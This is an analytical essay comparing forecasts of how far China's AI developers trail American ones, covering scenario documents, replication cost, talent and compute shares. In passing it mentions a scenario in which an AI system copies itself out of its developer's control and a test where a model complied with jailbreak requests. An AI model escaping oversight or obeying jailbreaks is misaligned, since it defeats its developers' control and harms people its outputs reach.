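Within a few months of the scenario's publication, a critic complained online that it ignores open models, and made much the same complaint about *Situational Awareness*. The critic argued that if the best open models trail the best closed ones by about a year, as Epoch AI estimated at the time, then anyone can do in 2028 whatever a leading company can do in 2027. A company can monitor and restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

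The critic supported this point with details from the scenario. In one ending, tests in February 2028 show that a new model could plan the release of an organism capable of destroying the biosphere. If open models lag by a year, a model with the same knowledge would be free to download by early 2029, but the scenario neither describes this nor explains why it wouldn't happen. The critic thought the slower ending made this problem worse, because the world would wait longer for protective AI while open models kept improving.

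The critic is wrong on one point, because *AI 2027* does mention open models. In the scenario's early 2026, several public models match Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model a few months earlier, and one of them has open weights. That sentence was probably in the original version, since *AI 2027* marks later additions with dates and this sentence has none. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model, and open models play no further part before the story divides.

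Kokotajlo agreed with the critic that open models might stay about a year behind, but argued that this would hardly matter once AI was doing most AI research. A year is already a long time in the field, he wrote, but "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". He thought a minor developer might release an open equivalent of the best February 2027 model in 2028, though he didn't think this was guaranteed. By then, he argued, governments would have vastly more capable systems, which could find would-be attackers and contain the damage if one succeeded. He said the story doesn't explain this because the group had very limited space and it "didn't seem worth talking about".

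He also said he wasn't confident and encouraged the critic to write a counter-scenario. On the nearer danger of engineered viruses before 2028, he thought open models would be too weak to do the whole job and few groups wanted to do it. He would be much more concerned if there were evidence of, for example, ten groups with the motive but without the knowledge.

The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI improves once it automates its own research. If algorithms advance 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers, a one-year lag equals 25 years of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo's reply is strong. If they advance only twice as fast, the lag equals two years, and a model two years behind can still do a lot of good or harm. The critic asked for surveys or formal arguments showing that other researchers expected the faster case. Kokotajlo pointed to his own group's research and said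 he wouldn't trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject.

The group's later changes weaken his position a little. In July 2025 they updated the forecast behind the scenario, which pushed the median date for an AI that can outperform the best human programmers a year and a half later. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already explained in a note that a later date for that milestone would also lengthen their forecast of what follows. By their own reasoning, open models would remain relevant for longer than the original story implies.

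Open models a few months behind the leader also matter in scenarios without an intelligence explosion. They would compete for customers, limit what the leader can charge, and let governments run AI on their own machines. A scenario writer who leaves them out has to assume very rapid progress, or a law or business decision that stops their release.

### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

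*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives open models a much larger part. It was published on 10 July 2025, nearly six months after R1. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control its development, and each has two endings. They are meant to help policymakers test plans against a range of outcomes, so they didn't have to settle on one lag.

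In the Big AI scenario, Chinese companies "struggle to maintain their early-2025 momentum" because they can't buy the best chips, and by early 2027 they lag by more than a year. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which also keeps newcomers out. Five American companies end up dominating the market.

The Take-off scenario starts from the same moment but takes the opposite course. By the end of 2025, several open-source developers in China are only a few months behind the three leading American companies. One of them, the fictional UnboundAI, makes up for its shortage of chips with more efficient algorithms. The Chinese president then arranges an alliance between UnboundAI and a domestic technology giant, which gives UnboundAI five times as much compute. UnboundAI keeps publishing its models but becomes more secretive about its data and infrastructure.

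The phrase "early-2025 momentum" almost certainly refers to the weeks when DeepSeek was in the news, though the company isn't named there. In Big AI, China never gets closer than it did then, while in Take-off that moment is an early stage of a long chase. Both readings were consistent with the evidence in July 2025, because a single release shows how far behind a follower is on one date, and it takes several more to establish whether the gap is growing.

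The Arms race scenario resembles *AI 2027*, published three months earlier. China's companies form a consortium with the government, pool their compute and move to a new site near a large power station, this time the Three Gorges Dam. They also stop publishing weights. Chinese intelligence waits for a better American model before stealing it, succeeds in early 2027, and China catches up by June. The United States then pulls ahead again because China has weaker infrastructure and lacks the know-how that American staff have built up.

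The consortium's decision would matter well beyond China. European developers in this scenario are only about nine months behind because they built on earlier Chinese open models. A writer who assumes that China remains the main supplier has to consider what others would do if the supply stopped. R1 doesn't show what they would do, because its release terms let others build on it freely.

Elsewhere the main supplier of open models is American. In the Plateau scenario, where AI hits technical limits, it is a fictional company called OmniAI. In one ending, OmniAI matches the leader's breakthrough after just four months, helped by rivals who hired the leader's researchers and learned its methods. In Big AI, however, OmniAI's new agent disappoints, investors object to giving away products, and the company keeps its best models private. The American government then effectively stops the open release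 of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Similar limits appear elsewhere in the set. In the Diplomacy scenario, the United States and China agree to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP after an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control. A limit on training compute is easy to write into law, but compute is a poor measure of capability if developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Many people drew that lesson from R1, and a scenario that relies on a compute limit should also assume that someone will have to keep lowering it.

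The supplier of open models is therefore unsettled across the five stories. An American company has that role in two of them, although Chinese models had led the field since the previous December. This caution makes the set useful for planning, but it also means that no single line can show how R1 changed the expectations behind the stories.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, contains two scenarios for the competition between the United States and China. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese models discussed in the paper, and it stands to gain commercially from measures the paper recommends, such as tighter chip controls, action against distillation by Chinese developers, and government help in selling American AI abroad. The paper's facts may still be right, but the company had an interest in how it framed the choice between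 the scenarios.

In the first scenario, American policymakers tighten the controls, and by 2028 US models are "12-24 months ahead on intelligence", with the lead growing. If an American company makes a major advance that year, Chinese developers don't match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls further, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are also cheaper, and they run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. China also adopts AI faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces.

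Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" when it wrote, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The second scenario therefore roughly continues the present, while the first requires a lead at least two or three times as long as the one most observers saw. Anthropic presents the longer lead as something the right policies might secure, much as Aschenbrenner did when he contrasted a two-year lead with a two-month one.

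In this account, Chinese developers catch up by smuggling in restricted chips, renting similar chips in data centres outside China, and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation yields "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost", with American research spending covering the rest. On this view, replication is cheap only while developers can copy the leaders' models, and it would cost much more if the leaders could stop them.

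The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites found that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Yet this large difference in chips seems to have produced a difference of only several months in models. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers have evaded the restrictions. Another possibility is that following takes much less compute than leading, in which case stricter controls would lengthen the lead by less than the company hopes.

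Anthropic's two scenarios pair strict policy with a long US lead and loose policy with a short one, so the company doesn't have to choose between these explanations in public. Two other scenarios are also plausible enough to include. In one, the US closes every loophole and China stays close anyway. In the other, the US does little and China falls behind because its companies run short of money. The first of these would be the most useful test of Anthropic's advice, because following the advice in that scenario would have disappointing results.

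In the paper, Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. It also cites a US government test in which an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic does not base the 12-to-24-month figure on any of these points. The company's view of export controls had also changed little, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended them in an essay in January 2025, within days of R1's release.

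Anthropic's paper briefly observed that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. Two months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model at the time, and then published its weights. One release doesn't disprove a general trend, but this is the largest exception to it.

### The assumptions side by side

| Document | Date | Assumed lead | How followers catch up | Source of open models | Is DeepSeek given as a reason? |
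|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science, scenarios for 2030 | October 2023 | Left open | Left open | Unnamed developers, in one scenario | Written before R1 |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Two years or two months, depending on US policy | Faster building; theft of methods and weights | Open models struggle to compete | Written before R1 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 3–9 months over rivals; over China, 6 months in mid-2026 and 2 months after the theft | Pooled compute, smuggled chips, theft of weights | Unnamed developer, early 2026 | R1 serves as a comparison |
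| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | July 2025 | Four months over an American open-weight rival, in one ending | Hiring the leader's staff | American company | Not for the lag |
| The same, Big AI | July 2025 | More than a year over China by early 2027 | China fails to | American company, until it stops | Not for the lag, though "early-2025 momentum" hints at it |
| The same, Arms race | July 2025 | Small, then none in mid-2027, then growing again | Pooled compute, theft of weights | Chinese companies, until they stop | Not for the lag |
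| The same, Take-off | July 2025 | A few months over China at the end of 2025 | Efficient algorithms, state-backed alliance | Chinese companies, later the US leader too | Not for the lag |
| Anthropic, first scenario | May 2026 | 12–24 months over China in 2028 | US policy blocks the main routes | Not specified | Named, but not for the lead |
| The same, second scenario | May 2026 | A few months over China in 2028 | Distillation, smuggled chips, data centres abroad | Not specified | Named, but not for the lead |

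The range of assumed leads has hardly changed. The two leads Aschenbrenner gave in 2024, two months and two years, are close to the shortest and longest assumed since. But later writers give a lead in months for a specific date, which lets others check their estimates. R1 made this easier by providing a well-known pair of models to measure the gap between, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used it for that purpose.

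Scenario writers also continued to assume after R1 that compute decides who leads in the long run. Compute limits DeepCent even after the theft, holds China back in Big AI, and distinguishes Anthropic's two futures. *Why America Wins*, a later essay from the *AI 2027* group, argues the point at greater length.

The routes for catching up did change. In 2024 Aschenbrenner worried mostly about spies and factories, and two years later Anthropic added distillation and chips rented abroad. Anthropic based this on its own and other American developers' accounts of Chinese companies collecting their models' answers, along with press reports and smuggling prosecutions. The revision came after R1, and DeepSeek is one of several companies involved, but in its paper Anthropic doesn't present R1 as the reason for the change.

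The most visible shift for open models is that scenario writers began to imagine Chinese companies as the suppliers and to ask what would happen if those companies stopped supplying them. Market events had made this hard to avoid. But the Centre for Future Generations didn't cite DeepSeek as the reason for its choice, and the British government had already written a scenario around powerful open models in 2023.

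Replication cost, which had alarmed investors, received the least attention. The scenarios include figures for data centres, chips and months of lead, but they don't estimate what a follower would pay to match an existing capability. DeepCent's main shortcut is theft, and its costs aren't discussed. Anthropic claims that distillation makes copying cheap but doesn't say how cheap. Readers would need other evidence to work out whether a company with $50 million, or one with $5 billion, could follow the leader in these futures.

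## The view that leads are short because copying is cheap

Scenario writers said little about replication cost, but several analysts made it central to their argument in the first weeks after R1's release. They held that once one developer shows a new capability, others can reproduce it within months for much less money, so nobody should plan around a long lead.

Leading figures in the industry had assumed the opposite. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked in India about start-ups with around $10 million. He told investors that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with his company at training large models, but that it was their job to try anyway, Windows Central reports. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, he said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness about its technology, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong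 side of history’* (2025).

R1 doesn't quite refute his earlier remark, because DeepSeek was never a $10 million start-up. Gregory Allen notes in his March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022.

### From a demonstration to a copy

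Miles Brundage gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. Brundage worked at OpenAI when it was preparing to release GPT-2, an early language model, and later led its policy research. He recalls that whenever OpenAI made an advance, other companies matched it after "at most a few years but typically months", using a similar and fairly simple recipe. He says a developer needs only scale (millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers). He concludes that "there is no secret ingredient that the US can protect forever".

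Copying starts with a demonstration. Brundage compares R1 to Sputnik, which proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort. o1 was a similar demonstration for reasoning models, and according to *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group's analysis of US policy, it gave competitors an immediate incentive to adopt the same approach.

The recipe then spreads by several routes. Brundage gives most weight to the tips and tricks that researchers publish. Rhodium Group adds the open-weight models of Meta and the French company Mistral, which Chinese developers could study and build on. A follower can also distil a leader's model with only a customer account.

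Ideas also spread through staff. Dan Hendrycks thought the insights behind o1 had leaked slowly through party conversations in San Francisco, and that a team with the idea needed only a few months to replicate the result. Allen cites a press report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, visited the city in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, some of them OpenAI employees. The visit fits Hendrycks's account but doesn't prove that anyone passed on a secret.

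Followers save the most money by skipping the failed experiments that a leader has to pay for. DeepSeek still paid for some failures, and it had started work on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1. It may have reached R1 partly on its own, which makes R1 an imperfect example of copying. This only slightly weakens Brundage's argument, since two teams can easily find the same simple recipe.

The copying of DeepSeek's own work is a cleaner example. Less than seven weeks after R1's release, Allen reported that researchers at American universities had reproduced some of DeepSeek's results and that American companies were adapting its techniques.

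Brundage offers less evidence than his confidence suggests. He wrote the essay as a newspaper op-ed, gives no dates or costs for the earlier replications, and admits in a note that some of his claims need more support. The essay is useful as testimony from someone who watched rivals catch up several times, but readers can't check the individual cases.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Skill could be harder to copy than ideas. If most people who know how to train frontier models learned to do so in the United States, American policymakers could lengthen the US lead by persuading them to stay. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Stanford University study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked whether DeepSeek's researchers had trained there.

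OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, had usable records for 211 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever held an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, but only three of them were still there.

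The Hoover Institution, Stanford's policy research centre, published an update in June 2026, when DeepSeek had seven main papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was 53.5%, almost unchanged. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and those who had stayed longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there.

Some of the individual records look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but the interviewers in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview, describe his background as entirely local. The study's list of current American employers also includes a children's hospital in Boston. OpenAlex probably merged the records of some people who share a name. Such mistakes would mostly add false foreign affiliations, so the true share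 of authors who never left China is probably higher than the study found.

The studies trace careers, so they can't show how ideas travelled. But they do make it unlikely that DeepSeek caught up mainly by hiring people from American companies, and they give less reason to think the United States could lengthen its lead much by keeping foreign students.

The same 31 people worked on all seven papers, and few companies have a team with that much shared experience, which suggests a limit to the copying argument. In the ChinaTalk interview, Liang said that technology has no secrets but that "replication requires time and cost", and gave Nvidia's chips as an example of something easy to copy in theory but slow to copy in practice. This evidence concerns one well-funded company with an experienced staff, so it does not support a scenario in which anyone can follow the leader.

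### The free-riding problem

In February 2025, Rhodium Group identified five assumptions behind American AI policy:

- Chip controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking.
- Chinese AI would stay largely in its home market.
- Other countries would come to depend on American technology.
- American companies could protect their investments in frontier models from free-riding rivals.
- AI would need a huge expansion of the energy supply.

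Free riding means benefiting from someone else's research without paying for it. If followers can do this, the leader bears the whole cost of an advance and then has to compete on price with companies that didn't. Rhodium Group called the advantage that OpenAI gained from o1 "short-lived". It noted that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, even though OpenAI was thought to keep between half and three-quarters of what customers paid for its API. Cheaper rivals would reduce those margins, so Rhodium doubted that huge training runs for closed models would pay off, although it expected demand for compute to stay strong.

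Allen considers the worst case by comparing AI with the drug industry. A typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion and takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while a generic manufacturer can copy it for a tiny fraction of the cost. Companies still invest because a patent gives them 20 years of exclusive rights. Allen asks what would happen if frontier models were as expensive to invent and as cheap to copy as drugs but had no such protection.

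He doubts that the courts would provide it. OpenAI's terms of service forbid unauthorised distillation, but an American judgment would be hard to enforce in China. When the American chipmaker Micron accused the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua of stealing its trade secrets, Jinhua sued in a Chinese court, which barred Micron from selling 26 of its products in China.

The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. Once a drug company has developed a pill, it can make more for very little, but a model uses compute every time it answers. A follower with a good copy and few chips can't serve many customers, as DeepSeek found when it had to suspend new registrations after R1's release. Allen thinks the advantage in AI may be moving from secrets to data centres, which are harder to steal.

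### Whether a lead can be priced as an asset

Liang argued in the ChinaTalk interview that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was therefore its team. He had an incentive to say this because his company gives its models away, but some people who study the finances of closed developers have reached similar conclusions. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum post, estimates that open competitors catch up in 6 to 12 months and argues that this is too soon for a model to earn back its cost.

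Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* examines a more hopeful account from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei argues that because each new model costs far more than the last, a company can report an annual loss even though every model pays for itself. In his simplified example, each model earns twice what it cost to train. Suppose a company earns $2 billion in a year from a model that cost $1 billion, while spending $5 billion on the next one. It reports a $3 billion loss for the year, although the first model made a $1 billion profit.

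The example only works if customers keep paying premium prices for long enough. If revenue comes in evenly and a cheap rival ends the premium halfway through, the model does little better than break even.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the gross profit from the model's four months in service probably didn't cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Models have such short lives partly because of rivals, but also because developers replace their own models. Epoch AI didn't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a strong model attracts customers and funding, and much of the research carries over to its successors.

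A lead in one model is therefore a poor asset unless the company can produce the next lead. Investors seem to have accepted this for now, since the large increase in data-centre spending during 2025 and 2026 would make little sense if they had expected free riders to take most of the returns.

### Who keeps the savings

Brundage believes that copying is cheap but that compute still matters. He says that the companies with the most compute eventually benefit from the cheaper methods that followers learn, because they use them in their own next training runs. He credits this for OpenAI's API price cuts of more than 90% over time.

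R1 fits this pattern because DeepSeek published its methods. Allen expected American companies to gain more from them than Chinese ones, since they could apply the same techniques to far more chips. A follower that publishes its work helps the leader pull ahead again, although other followers can read it too.

Brundage therefore supported strict export controls and thought that the United States might keep the best models and serve more people with them. He accepted that automated engineers could produce "dramatically better models" in the United States if they set off an intelligence explosion, which is close to what happens in *AI 2027*. He rejected only the idea of an American monopoly, arguing that China would gain great military and economic power from AI even in second place, so the two countries would have to coexist and agree on some rules.

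On this view, a scenario should focus less on the length of the lead and more on what the country in second place can do with its models. A six-month lead could matter a great deal to a company competing for customers but very little to a government worried about biological weapons, because the follower would still get the dangerous capability six months later.

### Whether the pattern holds for costlier models

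People who hold this view disagree about how short a lead has to be. Brundage usually says months. In the last of his 21 judgements, Allen put the longest realistic American lead at a year or two, however strict the export controls. He supports those controls, which makes his low estimate somewhat more credible. His estimate conflicts with Anthropic's more optimistic scenario for 2028, in which the American lead keeps growing.

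R1 was a favourable case for quick copying. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted in a commentary that R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model. OpenAI's o3, announced a few weeks earlier, was still far ahead. Reasoning training was also still cheap, which Amodei didn't expect to last.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes a distinction that helps here. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls dramatically once someone has reached it. If the cost of a fixed level falls at a steady rate, a follower has to wait until it can afford that level:

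*waiting time in years = log(leader's cost ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year)*

Allen quotes an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a follower with a third of the leader's budget waits one year, and a follower with a tenth of it waits about two. If skipping the failed experiments halves the cost, the two-year wait falls to about 18 months. A follower that can already afford the leader's cost needs only enough time to learn the method and train a model.

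The formula is a simplification, but it explains why R1 came so quickly. The reasoning stage was cheap enough in 2024 for DeepSeek to pay for it at once. Under the formula, leads grow when the leader's spending grows faster than followers' budgets, so a more expensive frontier doesn't lengthen the wait if those budgets keep pace. Leads shrink when distillation or better chips make the cost of following fall faster.

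Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses similar reasoning to count potential followers. In his framework for the research organisation RAND, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth having as the cost drops. The model assumes that the cost falls, so its results don't independently confirm this, but they do suggest that scenario writers should let the number of followers grow over time.

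Liang's own estimates give some reason to doubt that following is cheap. In July 2024 he said that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to their models and training methods and half to their data. DeepSeek was working to close the gap, and V3 suggests that it made progress. But a follower with worse methods pays more for the same result, and a recipe that reached such a company late would save it less than the argument implies.

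The evidence since then is mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that at least one follower could still afford to come close to the American leaders in July 2026. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses leaked minutes of a meeting Liang held with investors, reports that he expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now while China pushed prices down. The minutes are second-hand, but a founder seeking money from investors has little reason to understate his company's chances.

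## The view that computing power still decides who leads

If every developer can learn a good method within months, the method gives nobody a lasting advantage, and the developer with the most chips should build the best model. People who hold this view mostly agree with Brundage about how quickly ideas spread, but unlike him, they think a lead can last for as long as one side has far more compute.

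Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that computing power still decides who leads in AI. He published it on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares crashed, to defend American limits on chip sales to China. It begins with an account of how the cost of AI changes over time, which scenario writers can use whatever they think of the limits.

### How the cost of AI changes

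Amodei starts with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Better methods and hardware make every level of performance cheaper. Amodei calls such a gain a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, a developer can solve 40% of the tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. Developers often find multipliers of about 1.2x and occasionally find ones of about 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms gave a gain of about 1.68x a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total gain, including hardware and engineering, was about 4x a year.

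He argues that developers put these savings into training smarter models, which are worth so much to them that they spend as much as before, or more. His company's later spending is consistent with his argument. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although part of that pays for serving customers.

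Occasionally developers also find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on more and more text. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning on reasoning, which was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Amodei called this temporary opening for followers a "crossover point" and expected it to close as companies raised spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. If he was right, the speed with which DeepSeek produced R1 is weak evidence of how quickly a follower can match a capability that cost its inventor billions.

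### Whether DeepSeek's cost was on trend

Amodei considered V3 a more impressive piece of engineering than R1, and he used the 4x guess to work out how surprising its cost should have been:

1. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. If costs fall 4x a year, an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by January 2025.
2. V3 was weaker than Sonnet and GPT-4o. Amodei put the difference at about 2x, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much even without any progress.
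3. Four times two is eight, so V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

Amodei's estimate is tilted towards his conclusion. Elsewhere in the essay he compares V3 with American models that were only seven to ten months older. Over that period a 4x yearly fall comes to 2.2x to 3.2x, and doubling it gives 4.5x to 6.3x. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost roughly $25 million to $35 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If the figure was $50 million, V3 beat the trend modestly, and at the older rate of 1.68x a year it beat the trend clearly.

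Under all these assumptions, V3 stays within a few multiples of the trend, far from the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. A scenario that already assumed rapidly falling costs needed little revision. In Amodei's view, the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then, and he described two possible worlds, depending on whether China had them too.

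If China gets millions of chips, both countries have such systems, and science and technology advance extremely fast in both. Amodei calls this world bipolar but doubts it would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and already has a larger industrial base. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies have the systems, at least for a time. He thinks this temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI, though he isn't sure.

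He saw well-enforced export controls as the only thing that could keep China in the second world. He argued that R1 didn't show the controls had failed, because they weren't designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion would be hard, and $100 billion harder still.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that people have more than these two futures to choose from. The objection applies to the forecast as well as the politics. A country short of chips could steal a finished model, as China does in *AI 2027*, or the two governments could agree on limits. China could also get enough chips to build such a system late, or to build it on time but run few copies.

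### From chip shares to a lag in months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quantified the same idea in *Why America Wins*, an essay replying to readers who thought the scenario underestimated China. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which tracks more than 500 systems, found the same shares for the United States and China.

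A fivefold advantage in compute can produce a lead of only a few months, because a model's quality depends on how much compute one project can use, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, not all of it used for AI, while OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project. American companies don't pool theirs, but the leading one grows to between 15% and 20% of the world's compute, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. The group forecasts that the Chinese project will lag by three to six months through 2028.

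The essay assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its controls badly and that China centralises almost all its compute within about a year, and it describes these assumptions as generous to China. The group says it would be wrong if AI doesn't begin to transform its own development until the 2030s, because by then China may be making large numbers of good chips itself and would be in a strong position. The group has since moved its forecast for automated programming later, which brings its timeline closer to that case.

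Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), the scenario's technical supplement, uses slightly different numbers. It gives China about 13% of world compute in 2027, with 12% going to its national project, so the American leader's advantage is even smaller. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe, draws heavily on Dean's.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both mention DeepSeek to explain why they kept their view of compute, so R1 did not cause a revision in either case.

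### Why the group discounts talent

Several readers asked whether China's researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. The group gave three reasons for doubting it.

It argued that algorithms leak between companies in both countries, so neither country can stay far ahead on methods. From this premise, which Brundage also used, it concluded that chips decide who leads.

It also argued that any gap in methods probably favoured the United States. R1 had looked remarkable for its price, but later comparisons suggested that Western models released around the same time performed better for the money. Although China graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, American companies recruit worldwide.

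The last reason is that researchers need compute to test ideas, so adding people without adding chips brings diminishing returns. In the group's model of automated research, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, speeds up progress only 25 times. By comparison, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers", according to the essay. This is consistent with OpenAI's budget, which is six times as large for compute as for staff.

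That comparison understates the effect of talent. If algorithmic progress sped up smoothly with the number of researchers, the group's figures would imply that doubling their number makes progress about 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling it about 1.9 times as fast. Nearly doubling the pace would matter in a race this close. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that methods leak, because leaks would also give American companies China's extra discoveries.

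In one of its points about DeepSeek, the group confused the cost of a training run with the cost of buying chips. The essay compared the reported $6 million training budget with a "real cost" of $1.6 billion. After a reader objected, Dean agreed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's site that the wording had mixed up the two. The error doesn't affect the shares of compute.

### What an advantage in chips is worth in months

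*Why America Wins* doesn't show how an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times becomes a lag of three to six months. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration. It assumes that leader and follower increase their compute at the same rate and use it equally well, so the follower does today what the leader could do when it had that much compute:

*lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

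According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, a company with 1.5 times as much compute as a rival is about three months ahead in compute, and one with twice as much is about five months ahead. Dean expected the leading company's total compute to grow more slowly, at 3.4x a year, which would make each of these leads longer.

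| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Lag if compute grows 5x a year | Lag if compute grows 3.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 23 months |

The first two rows match the group's forecast well, but the formula does badly on the other two. The group estimates that OpenAI had at least five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, which implies a lag of 12 to 17 months at the faster rate. R1 came out 130 days, or about four months, after o1.

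Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described even larger gaps at a summit in January 2026. He said that American developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). A hundredfold gap would put Chinese models almost three years behind.

The formula leaves out several things that could explain the difference:

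- **Efficiency.** A follower that borrows the leader's methods, or trains on its outputs, needs less compute than the leader did. A follower with worse methods needs more. If Liang was right in 2024 that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result, each ratio in the table should be four times larger.
- **What the chips are doing.** Developers also use compute to answer customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. A national project with few customers could match the research of a company that owned twice as many chips. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised this point under the group's essay.
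- **Slower growth.** Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that they could run out of room to do so within a few years. If growth fell to 2.5x a year, a twofold advantage would be worth nine months instead of five, though the leader would also be improving more slowly.

The formula also leaves out data, models that companies keep private, and AI that speeds up research. It is best used to check whether a scenario's chip shares and lag are consistent. A writer who assumes China has a tenth of the leader's compute and a three-month lag needs to explain how China makes up the difference.

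### How the shares have changed

By the end of 2025, China's share of the world's AI compute looked smaller than the group had assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% and that their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

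The estimate that China has 5% of the world's compute excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises China's share to about 8%, roughly what OpenAI alone was using.

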